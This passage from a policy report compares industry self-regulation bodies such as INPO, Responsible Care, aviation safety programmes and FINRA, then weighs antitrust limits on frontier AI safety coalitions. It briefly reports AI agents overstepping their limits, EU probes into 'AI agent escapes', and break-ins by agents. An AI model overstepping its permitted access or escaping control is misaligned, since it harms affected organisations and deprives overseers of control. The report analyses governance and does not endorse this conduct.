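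The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can close a plant. If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. The two worked together against Philadelphia Electric, whose Peach Bottom plant had pervasive safety problems, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO inspectors began reporting the problems in December 1984 and kept returning when the company's response fell short. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the company's reopening plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The National Commission regards this as when the industry accepted INPO's authority, nine years after INPO's founding.

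INPO is also well funded, with a budget of about $110 million a year, according to its own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). That is more than 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's income. INPO has about 375 staff, including about 70 on loan, and expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

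Nuclear safety has improved greatly since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and the National Commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. In its own latest annual ratings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed no reactor in the worst three of its five performance categories.

It is harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Federal regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more when their plants run without interruption. Rees judged INPO highly successful, but from a single detailed case study. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

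Outsiders cannot settle such disputes, because INPO shows a plant's results only to the industry, its insurer and sometimes the NRC. INPO's public statements are also hard to reconcile. In its chapter of the national report, written in January 2025, INPO described the goal of halving consequential events by 2030 as "proving to be challenging". A year later, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year.

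### Chemicals

Chemical companies faced a similar crisis after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another. Nash found that trade associations impose self-regulatory codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

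Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members all had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have, for example, a programme for reducing waste, but not to reduce it by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

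King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used a federal inventory in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. They then combined the scores by company and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

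Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully claim a large improvement. But the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted campaigners' and officials' attention to companies outside it.

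Their evidence is the strongest from any of the four industries, because they could use public data to compare companies inside and outside the programme. But members might have reported their emissions more thoroughly than non-members, which would make them look worse, and the models explain only a small part of the variation between companies. The study measures routine pollution, so it cannot show whether Responsible Care prevented accidents like the one at Bhopal.

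### Poor performers that join for cover

King and Lenox also found that companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted more than others in their branch, were large or well known, or depended more on chemicals. The well-known companies had the most to lose from a bad shared reputation. The polluters had another reason to join, because a careless company can share the other members' good name if outsiders cannot tell which members take the codes seriously. Economists call this adverse selection, and King and Lenox compare membership to a "smoke screen". Joining also gives a company less reason to improve, because its critics relax.

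Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats adverse selection, slack effort after joining and free riding as the three main threats to self-regulation. A year earlier, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that more polluting companies tended to join unless the association was willing to expel members. Later researchers, who corrected more carefully for companies choosing whether to join, estimated that between 1988 and 2001 members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

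From 2002 the association moved to replace self-assessment with certification by outside auditors. This made it harder for a company to join without adopting the required procedures. But the auditors certify a company's management system, and a company with excellent procedures can still have high emissions. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so they can't show whether certification worked.

The National Commission described Responsible Care more favorably, citing research that found executives of leading companies pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. Chief executives in INPO also press laggards, but they have grades from inspectors who visited the plants, while the chemical executives had only each company's reports on itself.

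### Commercial aviation

U.S. airlines learned to share warnings after an avoidable crash. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, removes names before it shares the reports. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

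The Commercial Aviation Safety Team formed in 1997, after several fatal crashes. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA studied past accidents together, agreed on the most useful precautions and tracked whether airlines adopted them. They aimed to cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 80% in ten years, and the team later reported a fall of 83%.

The team cannot take credit for all of this. Flying had been getting safer for decades before the team existed. According to the National Commission, there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by about 97% or 98%. The team also started from an unusually bad period, so the record would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Some of its best measures, such as alarms that warn pilots of high ground, became compulsory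 under FAA rules. Nobody has separated the effect of cooperation from those of regulation and better aircraft, though cooperation plausibly helped the industry find the right measures sooner.

Aviation also shows the limits of sharing data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA's own data showed helicopters and aeroplanes coming close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. Nobody with the power to change the routes had acted on this data.

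The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. The National Commission praised this in 2011 as a good way to share scarce experts. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. Foreign airlines operated both planes, so the crashes do not appear in the safety record of American carriers.

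### Stockbrokers

FINRA, which Demis Hassabis named as his model for a frontier AI body, has far more formal power than the others. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to it. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* describes a statutory mission to enforce federal securities law as well as its own rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

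FINRA uses these powers often. Its *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024. That year FINRA expelled four firms, barred 182 people from the industry and ordered $24 million in compensation for customers.

Recent trends are harder to interpret. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which uses a different method, found that cases fell by 22% in 2025, to 431, while total sanctions rose by 77% to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The rise in sanctions doesn't clearly reflect a focus on serious cases, because the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10 and compensation for customers fell by 35%, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Subtracting fines and compensation from the totals leaves about $5 million in 2024 and $64 million in 2025, so most of the increase came from orders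 to give up improper profits.

Critics who want tougher enforcement point to Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford, brokerage operators whose multibillion-dollar frauds went undetected for years. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Cop Finra Goes Quiet On The Beat As Its Caseload Plunges* found that in one year FINRA issued press releases on only 10 of its 426 enforcement actions, compared with 63 releases in 2015. FINRA replied that it had fewer cases because it had driven out many bad firms and individuals. Either less misconduct or less enforcement effort could reduce the number of cases, so we cannot tell from that number alone who is right.

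Member firms complain that FINRA is too harsh. In June 2026, FINRA published a review by two outside experts with 24 recommendations. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* says the recommendations would address many of those complaints. They include consulting a firm before demanding information from it and letting firms challenge such demands before a neutral judge. Firms that cannot leave FINRA have a fair claim to such protections, although the protections would also slow investigations. Some members of Congress would go further. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a bill that would move FINRA's powers to the SEC.

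FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has become less active at the same time as its supervisor, the SEC. The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 cases in the 2026 financial year, the fewest since 1991.

### Conditions for effective self-regulation

The four cases differ in whether an accident hurts the whole industry, whether a regulator backs the private body, whether anyone can see how well members perform, and whether a member that performs poorly loses something it needs.

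| | INPO | Responsible Care | Airline safety work | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reputation** | Very strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| **Regulator behind it** | The NRC can close a plant | No regulator enforced the codes | The FAA can ground an airline | The SEC supervises it |
| **Who sees performance** | Inspectors, rival executives, the insurer | Each company, until outside certification; emissions data are public | Airlines, unions and the FAA | Examiners, though fraud is easy to hide |
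| **Penalty that hurts** | Dearer insurance, lost jobs, closure | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Action by the FAA | Fines, bars and expulsion from the industry |
| **Result** | Large improvement, cause uncertain | No faster progress than non-members | Large improvement, credit shared | Many sanctions, effect on fraud unknown |

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use lessons from nuclear power and aviation to make recommendations to AI industry consortia and national regulators. They are fairly optimistic, concluding that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by using developers' expertise and resources. But they chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, so Responsible Care is a better guide to how self-regulation fails.

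Frontier AI companies meet the condition of a shared reputation fairly well, as their leaders say, but so did chemical companies. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, while a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly if people think badly of the industry. A trade association can improve the industry's reputation without reducing pollution, and AI developers could likewise improve theirs without reducing the risks they create.

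INPO's members also had less to lose by cooperating. King and Lenox report Rees's view that INPO benefited from having few members and from government regulation that limited competition between them. A utility rarely lost customers by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. AI also has few developers, but they compete for the same customers and researchers. However, INPO's members kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them rivals.

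**INPO was backed by a credible regulator.** Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because INPO could be friendly as long as everyone knew that the NRC would not be. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) has no equivalent regulator behind it. Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) noted that SAFA did not yet have legal status in late September 2026.

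In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the financial record that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Simpson and colleagues also addressed some of their advice to regulators, so they evidently don't expect consortia to work alone.

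Frontier AI is weakest on observable performance. A nuclear operator can count emergency shutdowns, which are common enough to measure and give warning of worse events. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that there is no settled science of assessment for AI. Models become too capable for the tests, results come without stated uncertainty, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after the examiners leave.

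Incident counts might be AI's equivalent of emergency shutdowns, because agents overstep their limits often enough to measure. If every developer counted these incidents the same way and adjusted for how much its agents worked, a coalition could compare members and spot declining safety before a disaster. Developers would need some protection for honest reports, as pilots have, or the company with the best monitoring would look the most dangerous. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to publish their emissions. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who are hard to find without such data.

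Who writes the standards also matters. INPO stays out of lobbying to protect its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, and an industry representative told the National Commission that those standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". FINRA reserves a majority of its board for people from outside the industry. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further and bar AI companies from funding any work that defines what counts as safe, while letting them pay for testing equipment.

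Insurance makes leaving INPO expensive, and the law does the same for FINRA. SAFA currently has neither kind of support. Without a penalty that outweighs the savings from carelessness, SAFA risks the same adverse selection as Responsible Care, because a developer with weak safeguards would gain the most from a certificate it could not lose.

SAFA may also have less time than INPO, which needed nine years to establish its authority. Amodei forecasts major damage by AI agents within a year.

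## Can rival developers lawfully coordinate on safety?

AI developers compete for the same customers, which the nuclear utilities in INPO seldom did. An agreement among developers to slow down therefore resembles a cartel, in which rivals agree to sell less or charge more. Both restrict output, the quantity and quality of what reaches customers.

A coalition may benefit from an agreement whether or not it improves safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers agree to postpone their next models by six months. They lose $6 billion in sales but save $10 billion they would have spent trying to outdo one another. Their customers lose $30 billion because they have to use older models. If the delay prevents $100 billion of expected harm, the world gains $74 billion, and the developers gain $19 billion because they would have borne 15% of that harm. If it prevents no harm, the world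 loses $26 billion and the developers still gain $4 billion. They would sign in either case, so their willingness to sign doesn't show that the agreement improves safety. Counting members' joint profits made the coalition more careful in earlier examples, but it also gives the coalition a reason to act as a cartel.

### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that companies made an agreement and that it was unreasonable. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September raises no problem under section 1 if OpenAI made the decision alone.

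Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that judges do not consider justifications for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or impose "naked" limits on output, meaning limits that serve no larger joint project. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), so a court might condemn it without considering why the companies agreed to it.

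Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s an American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was dangerous.

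That precedent is a problem for any coalition that wants to reduce external risks, because judges look mainly at effects on competition in the market concerned, and outsiders such as Hugging Face may not be buyers in that market. A court might therefore refuse to weigh the harm that developers most need to internalise. Felstead thinks judges could be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. No court has decided this, so a company's lawyers have to plan for the less favourable answer.

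David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints, which are limits that a larger legitimate collaboration needs. This is persuasive when an accident would damage the AI market itself, for instance by frightening customers away or leading governments to ban products, but less so for an attack on a hospital that leaves AI sales unchanged.

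The possible damages make developers cautious. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so the customers in the example could claim $90 billion. The developers would gain only $19 billion even if the postponement prevented the full $100 billion of harm, so they would refuse to sign if they thought their chance of losing in court was more than 21%.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Act guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and that it can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. If damages were $30 billion instead of $90 billion, the developers would accept up to a 63% chance of losing. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so the postponement would not qualify. Since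 2004 the Act has also covered bodies that write technical standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals, but this does not protect the companies that take part in them.

### Which joint acts are risky

The legal risk rises as rivals move from sharing knowledge to jointly deciding what each may build or sell. The legal treatment shown in the table is a forecast, since the actual treatment would depend on the details of each agreement.

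| Joint act | What competition could lose | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing safety research** | Little, unless it reveals product plans | Rule of reason; the 1984 research Act can limit damages |
| **Sharing incident reports** | Secrecy about unreleased models | Rule of reason, with some protection for cybersecurity data |
| **Common tests** | Designs that the tests disfavour | Rule of reason, if the tests are open and objective |
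| **Agreed release conditions** | Products that fail the conditions or arrive late | Uncertain |
| **Agreed limits on training** | New models, and the rivalry to build them | Possibly illegal per se |

An incident report saying that an unreleased model misbehaved in March also reveals that the model exists and roughly when to expect it, and rivals could use that information to relax their own efforts. A neutral body could reduce this risk by removing such details before passing reports on, as NASA removes pilots' names from aviation safety reports. Congress exempted the exchange of data on cyber threats from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act's wording already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but would prefer an explicit provision.

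When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. Felstead suggests they may have feared that regulators would object to work on unreleased models. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because, as Holland & Knight point out, a company can admit them without coordinating with a competitor.

Release conditions are the hardest to classify. An agreement that no model should go on sale until it passes a published test looks like an ordinary safety standard if each developer still chooses its own dates, but it looks like a cartel if a committee of rivals decides case by case when each member may launch. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols with slower releases as a side effect. Antitrust economists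 look first at whether output falls, so better wording would help only if the protocols actually improved safety.

Limits on training carry the most legal risk, though the amount depends on their design. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of coordinated pausing. Felstead finds little risk in voluntary pauses but serious risk in a contract between developers. The risk falls between these if each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Notification duties, verification and penalties make members more likely to keep a promise, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the members made one.

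### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of those benefits and restrict competition no more than necessary. It also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that European enforcers can act on concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. Developers that signal their intentions to one another could therefore face more legal risk in Europe than in America.

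Joint research has clearer protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 EU regulation on the expected benefits to consumers when companies with complementary skills work together. The regulation exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, but generally not those that limit output.

Cooperation on safety can become unlawful when competitors agree not to exceed a minimum standard. Carmakers legitimately worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes, but then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. An AI coalition should therefore set minimum standards and leave members free to exceed them. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former Justice Department official, similarly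 warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could bring charges of manipulating quality.

### The dispute of 2026

When Amodei proposed slowing down in September, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

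Lehane and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed, because they were discussing different activities. Lehane's point holds for research, and probably for common tests. Amodei wanted to discuss limits on the pace of development, where the legal danger is real. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026), a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, takes a position close to OpenAI's, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The request may also have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad" exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

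In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, spoke cautiously about collaboration between AI companies. He said his team discussed every day how to balance a strong AI industry against the risk of unlawful collaboration, and Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he was open to "creative solutions". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly been working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, but he would say only that the department monitored such matters.

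Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was more hostile to Amodei's request, because he thought new regulations would keep challengers out while an antitrust exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

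On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They say the companies reached this agreement mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. The plaintiffs also cite the July "Pacing the Frontier" statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

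The plaintiffs will probably have the most difficulty proving an agreement. Executives do not promise one another anything by publicly praising the same proposal, and the July signatories were employees calling for government action. Private messages that set out limits or dates would be much stronger evidence. The plaintiffs must also show that an agreement slowed development and that subscribers lost something as a result.

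The case was still at an early stage in November. The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split off from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and the judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling gives little indication of whether the companies broke the law. In a suit with the opposite aim, non-profit groups asked a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

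Five days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. A third objected to asking antitrust officials to weigh safety against competition, because the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably forbids it and the officials lack the expertise. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published no count of the responses, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how many specialists hold each view.

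### Do safety standards keep competitors out?

Ferguson, Sacks and Aidan Gomez of Cohere suspect that safety rules would protect the companies that write them. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor's model can clear it. Even without a threshold, coalition members can gain an advantage through access to a model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that scans critical infrastructure for security flaws, gave its members exclusive use of a model that the company described as far ahead of anything on public sale. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, expressed the same suspicion when it compared Amodei's plan to a "club" that drafts its membership rules before announcing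 the guest list.

Companies have used safety standards to exclude competitors before. In 1980 producers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code that many American states and cities turned into law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel conduit producer immunity from antitrust liability. The association was respected and its vote was open, so open membership alone does not prevent capture.

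Defenders of AI standards reply that thresholds can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's frontier AI law already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam notes in *United States*. Exemptions matter because compliance has fixed costs. If audits cost a hypothetical $100 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 20% at one that earns $500 million.

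But thresholds mainly protect companies that are no threat to the leaders. A developer three months behind the frontier is a serious competitor, and a capability threshold strict enough to be useful would probably cover it. A threshold based on computing power might exempt it, but then the standards would not apply to a model about as dangerous as the leaders'. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If so, this conflict between safety and open entry will get worse.

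The content of the rules matters more to open-weight developers than their cost. Nobody can recall open weights, so a rule requiring developers to be able to recall their models would effectively ban open-weight models above the threshold. Such a ban may be justified, but members who wanted only to reduce the danger should be willing to accept other proof, such as tests showing that a model lacks the dangerous abilities and that users cannot easily restore them. A ban would also sacrifice some safety, since Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in.

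The charge is still a forecast. In the same August interview, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that he worried more about chips, power and construction. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would also start with its founders' own models, so they would bear the burden first. This could change if large customers began to insist on its certificate. In the example of five developers, a private benefit worth more than $2 billion to each member was enough to make everyone join and stay. An entrant that could not afford to meet the standards would lose that benefit and might not survive. A coalition therefore needs a certificate that is valuable enough to attract large, careless developers but that careful new developers can still afford to earn.

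SAFA could make it harder for members to use its standards to exclude rivals by having an independent board majority, publishing its reasons for each threshold and allowing appeals to someone outside the industry. Members should also avoid agreeing to boycott non-members, since a joint refusal to deal is itself a common antitrust offence. The coalition faces much less legal risk if customers decide independently to buy only certified models.

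### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

Government encouragement alone does not make an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their price-fixing programme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House's advice to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to settle standards among themselves and the White House Accord therefore provide no defence. The available legal protections differ in who grants them and whom they bind.

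| Remedy | Who must act | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency guidance** | Justice Department and FTC | Uncertainty about federal enforcement | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| **Advance review letter** | Justice Department, on request | A federal case over one described plan | The same, and the companies must disclose the plan |
| **Statutory safe harbour** | Congress | Whatever suits Congress specifies | Slow to pass and hard to correct |
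| **Section 708 agreement** | The president's delegate and the attorney general | Federal and state antitrust suits over approved actions | Needs a national-defence purpose and close supervision |

**Agency guidance** would be the easiest option to adopt. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the government's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption, but he voted against the withdrawal, so he doesn't necessarily oppose guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were updating the guidelines. Several respondents to their inquiry asked for protection for AI safety work. One think tank proposed a safe harbour for research partners with a combined market share of up to 25%, a limit that the leading developers might exceed. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when judges should assess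 a pause under the rule of reason.

**An advance review letter** is more specific. Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, which wanted to run a platform for companies to share information about cyberattacks. SAFA's rules on incident reports could go through the same procedure. A letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can sue over conduct the government accepts, but it might persuade a judge that the companies acted in good faith.

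**A statutory safe harbour** could stop private suits as well. Felstead suggests amending the research Act to allow temporary limits on output, subject to review, when companies can link them to a specific danger such as a newly discovered capability. Congress could also exempt the exchange of safety information, as it did for cyber threats. One of the Chamber's experts feared that short-term politics would shape an exemption and that technology would make it obsolete. Another doubted that Congress would produce a coherent one. A law that required developers to stop at a dangerous threshold would protect them better than an exemption, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its rivals.

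Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the president's delegates bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that carry out an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials must supervise the meetings and keep a transcript, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

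Section 708 suits incident reporting and the containment of AI agents that might attack infrastructure. Using it to limit training would be more doubtful, since companies have used Section 708 agreements mainly to provide more of something, such as protective equipment or shipping. The administration would also have to approve such a limit, and Tom's Hardware reports that the president called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". An American agreement would not protect its members in Europe, where the European Commission could still investigate its effects on European customers.

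## How do coalitions compare with national regulation on risks that cross borders?

A government can order developers to do what competition law might prevent them from agreeing to do. It can also act for people who have no place in a coalition of companies. But governments answer mainly to their own residents, and a model trained in California can cause harm in Canberra or Lagos.

### The share of harm a state counts

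Governments can apply the same share-of-harm rule as developers, with a different share. In the earlier example, a safety measure prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide. The five developers together bear $15 billion of that harm, so they refuse the measure if it costs $20 billion. Suppose that the residents of one state, including any developers based there, bear a quarter of the harm (another invented number). A government that counted all their losses would count $25 billion, so it would require the measure at a cost of $20 billion but not at $40 billion, even though the measure would still leave the world $60 billion better off.

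Regulation by this state therefore adds the measures that cost between $15 billion and $25 billion. A small state whose residents bore 5% of the harm would count $5 billion, which is less than the developers already count, so its regulation might add nothing.

The calculation assumes that residents pay for the whole measure, which is roughly right when the developer is a domestic company. Residents pay much less when the developer is foreign, because most of the lost profit falls on shareholders and staff abroad. If residents bore a quarter of the harm and a quarter of the cost, the government would require exactly the measures that are good for the world. If they still bore a quarter of the harm but only a tenth of the cost, it would accept measures costing up to $250 billion to prevent $100 billion of harm worldwide. States that host developers are therefore likely to require too little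 of them, while states that only buy AI could require too much. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. European users also lose when a foreign company delays a product, which gives their governments some reason for restraint.

A host state may also value its lead over rival states. If its government thought the $20 billion measure would cost it a further $10 billion in military and diplomatic advantage, the total cost of $30 billion would exceed the $25 billion gain to its residents, and it would refuse. It would also refuse if developers it could not regulate undid half of the reduction, since its residents would then gain only $12.5 billion.

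After the July break-ins, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, Bloomberg reports. It is natural for a regulator to ask about harm in its own jurisdiction, but people in countries without a capable regulator have nobody to ask on their behalf.

### What governments can now require

The EU has the broadest powers in force. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market.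 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

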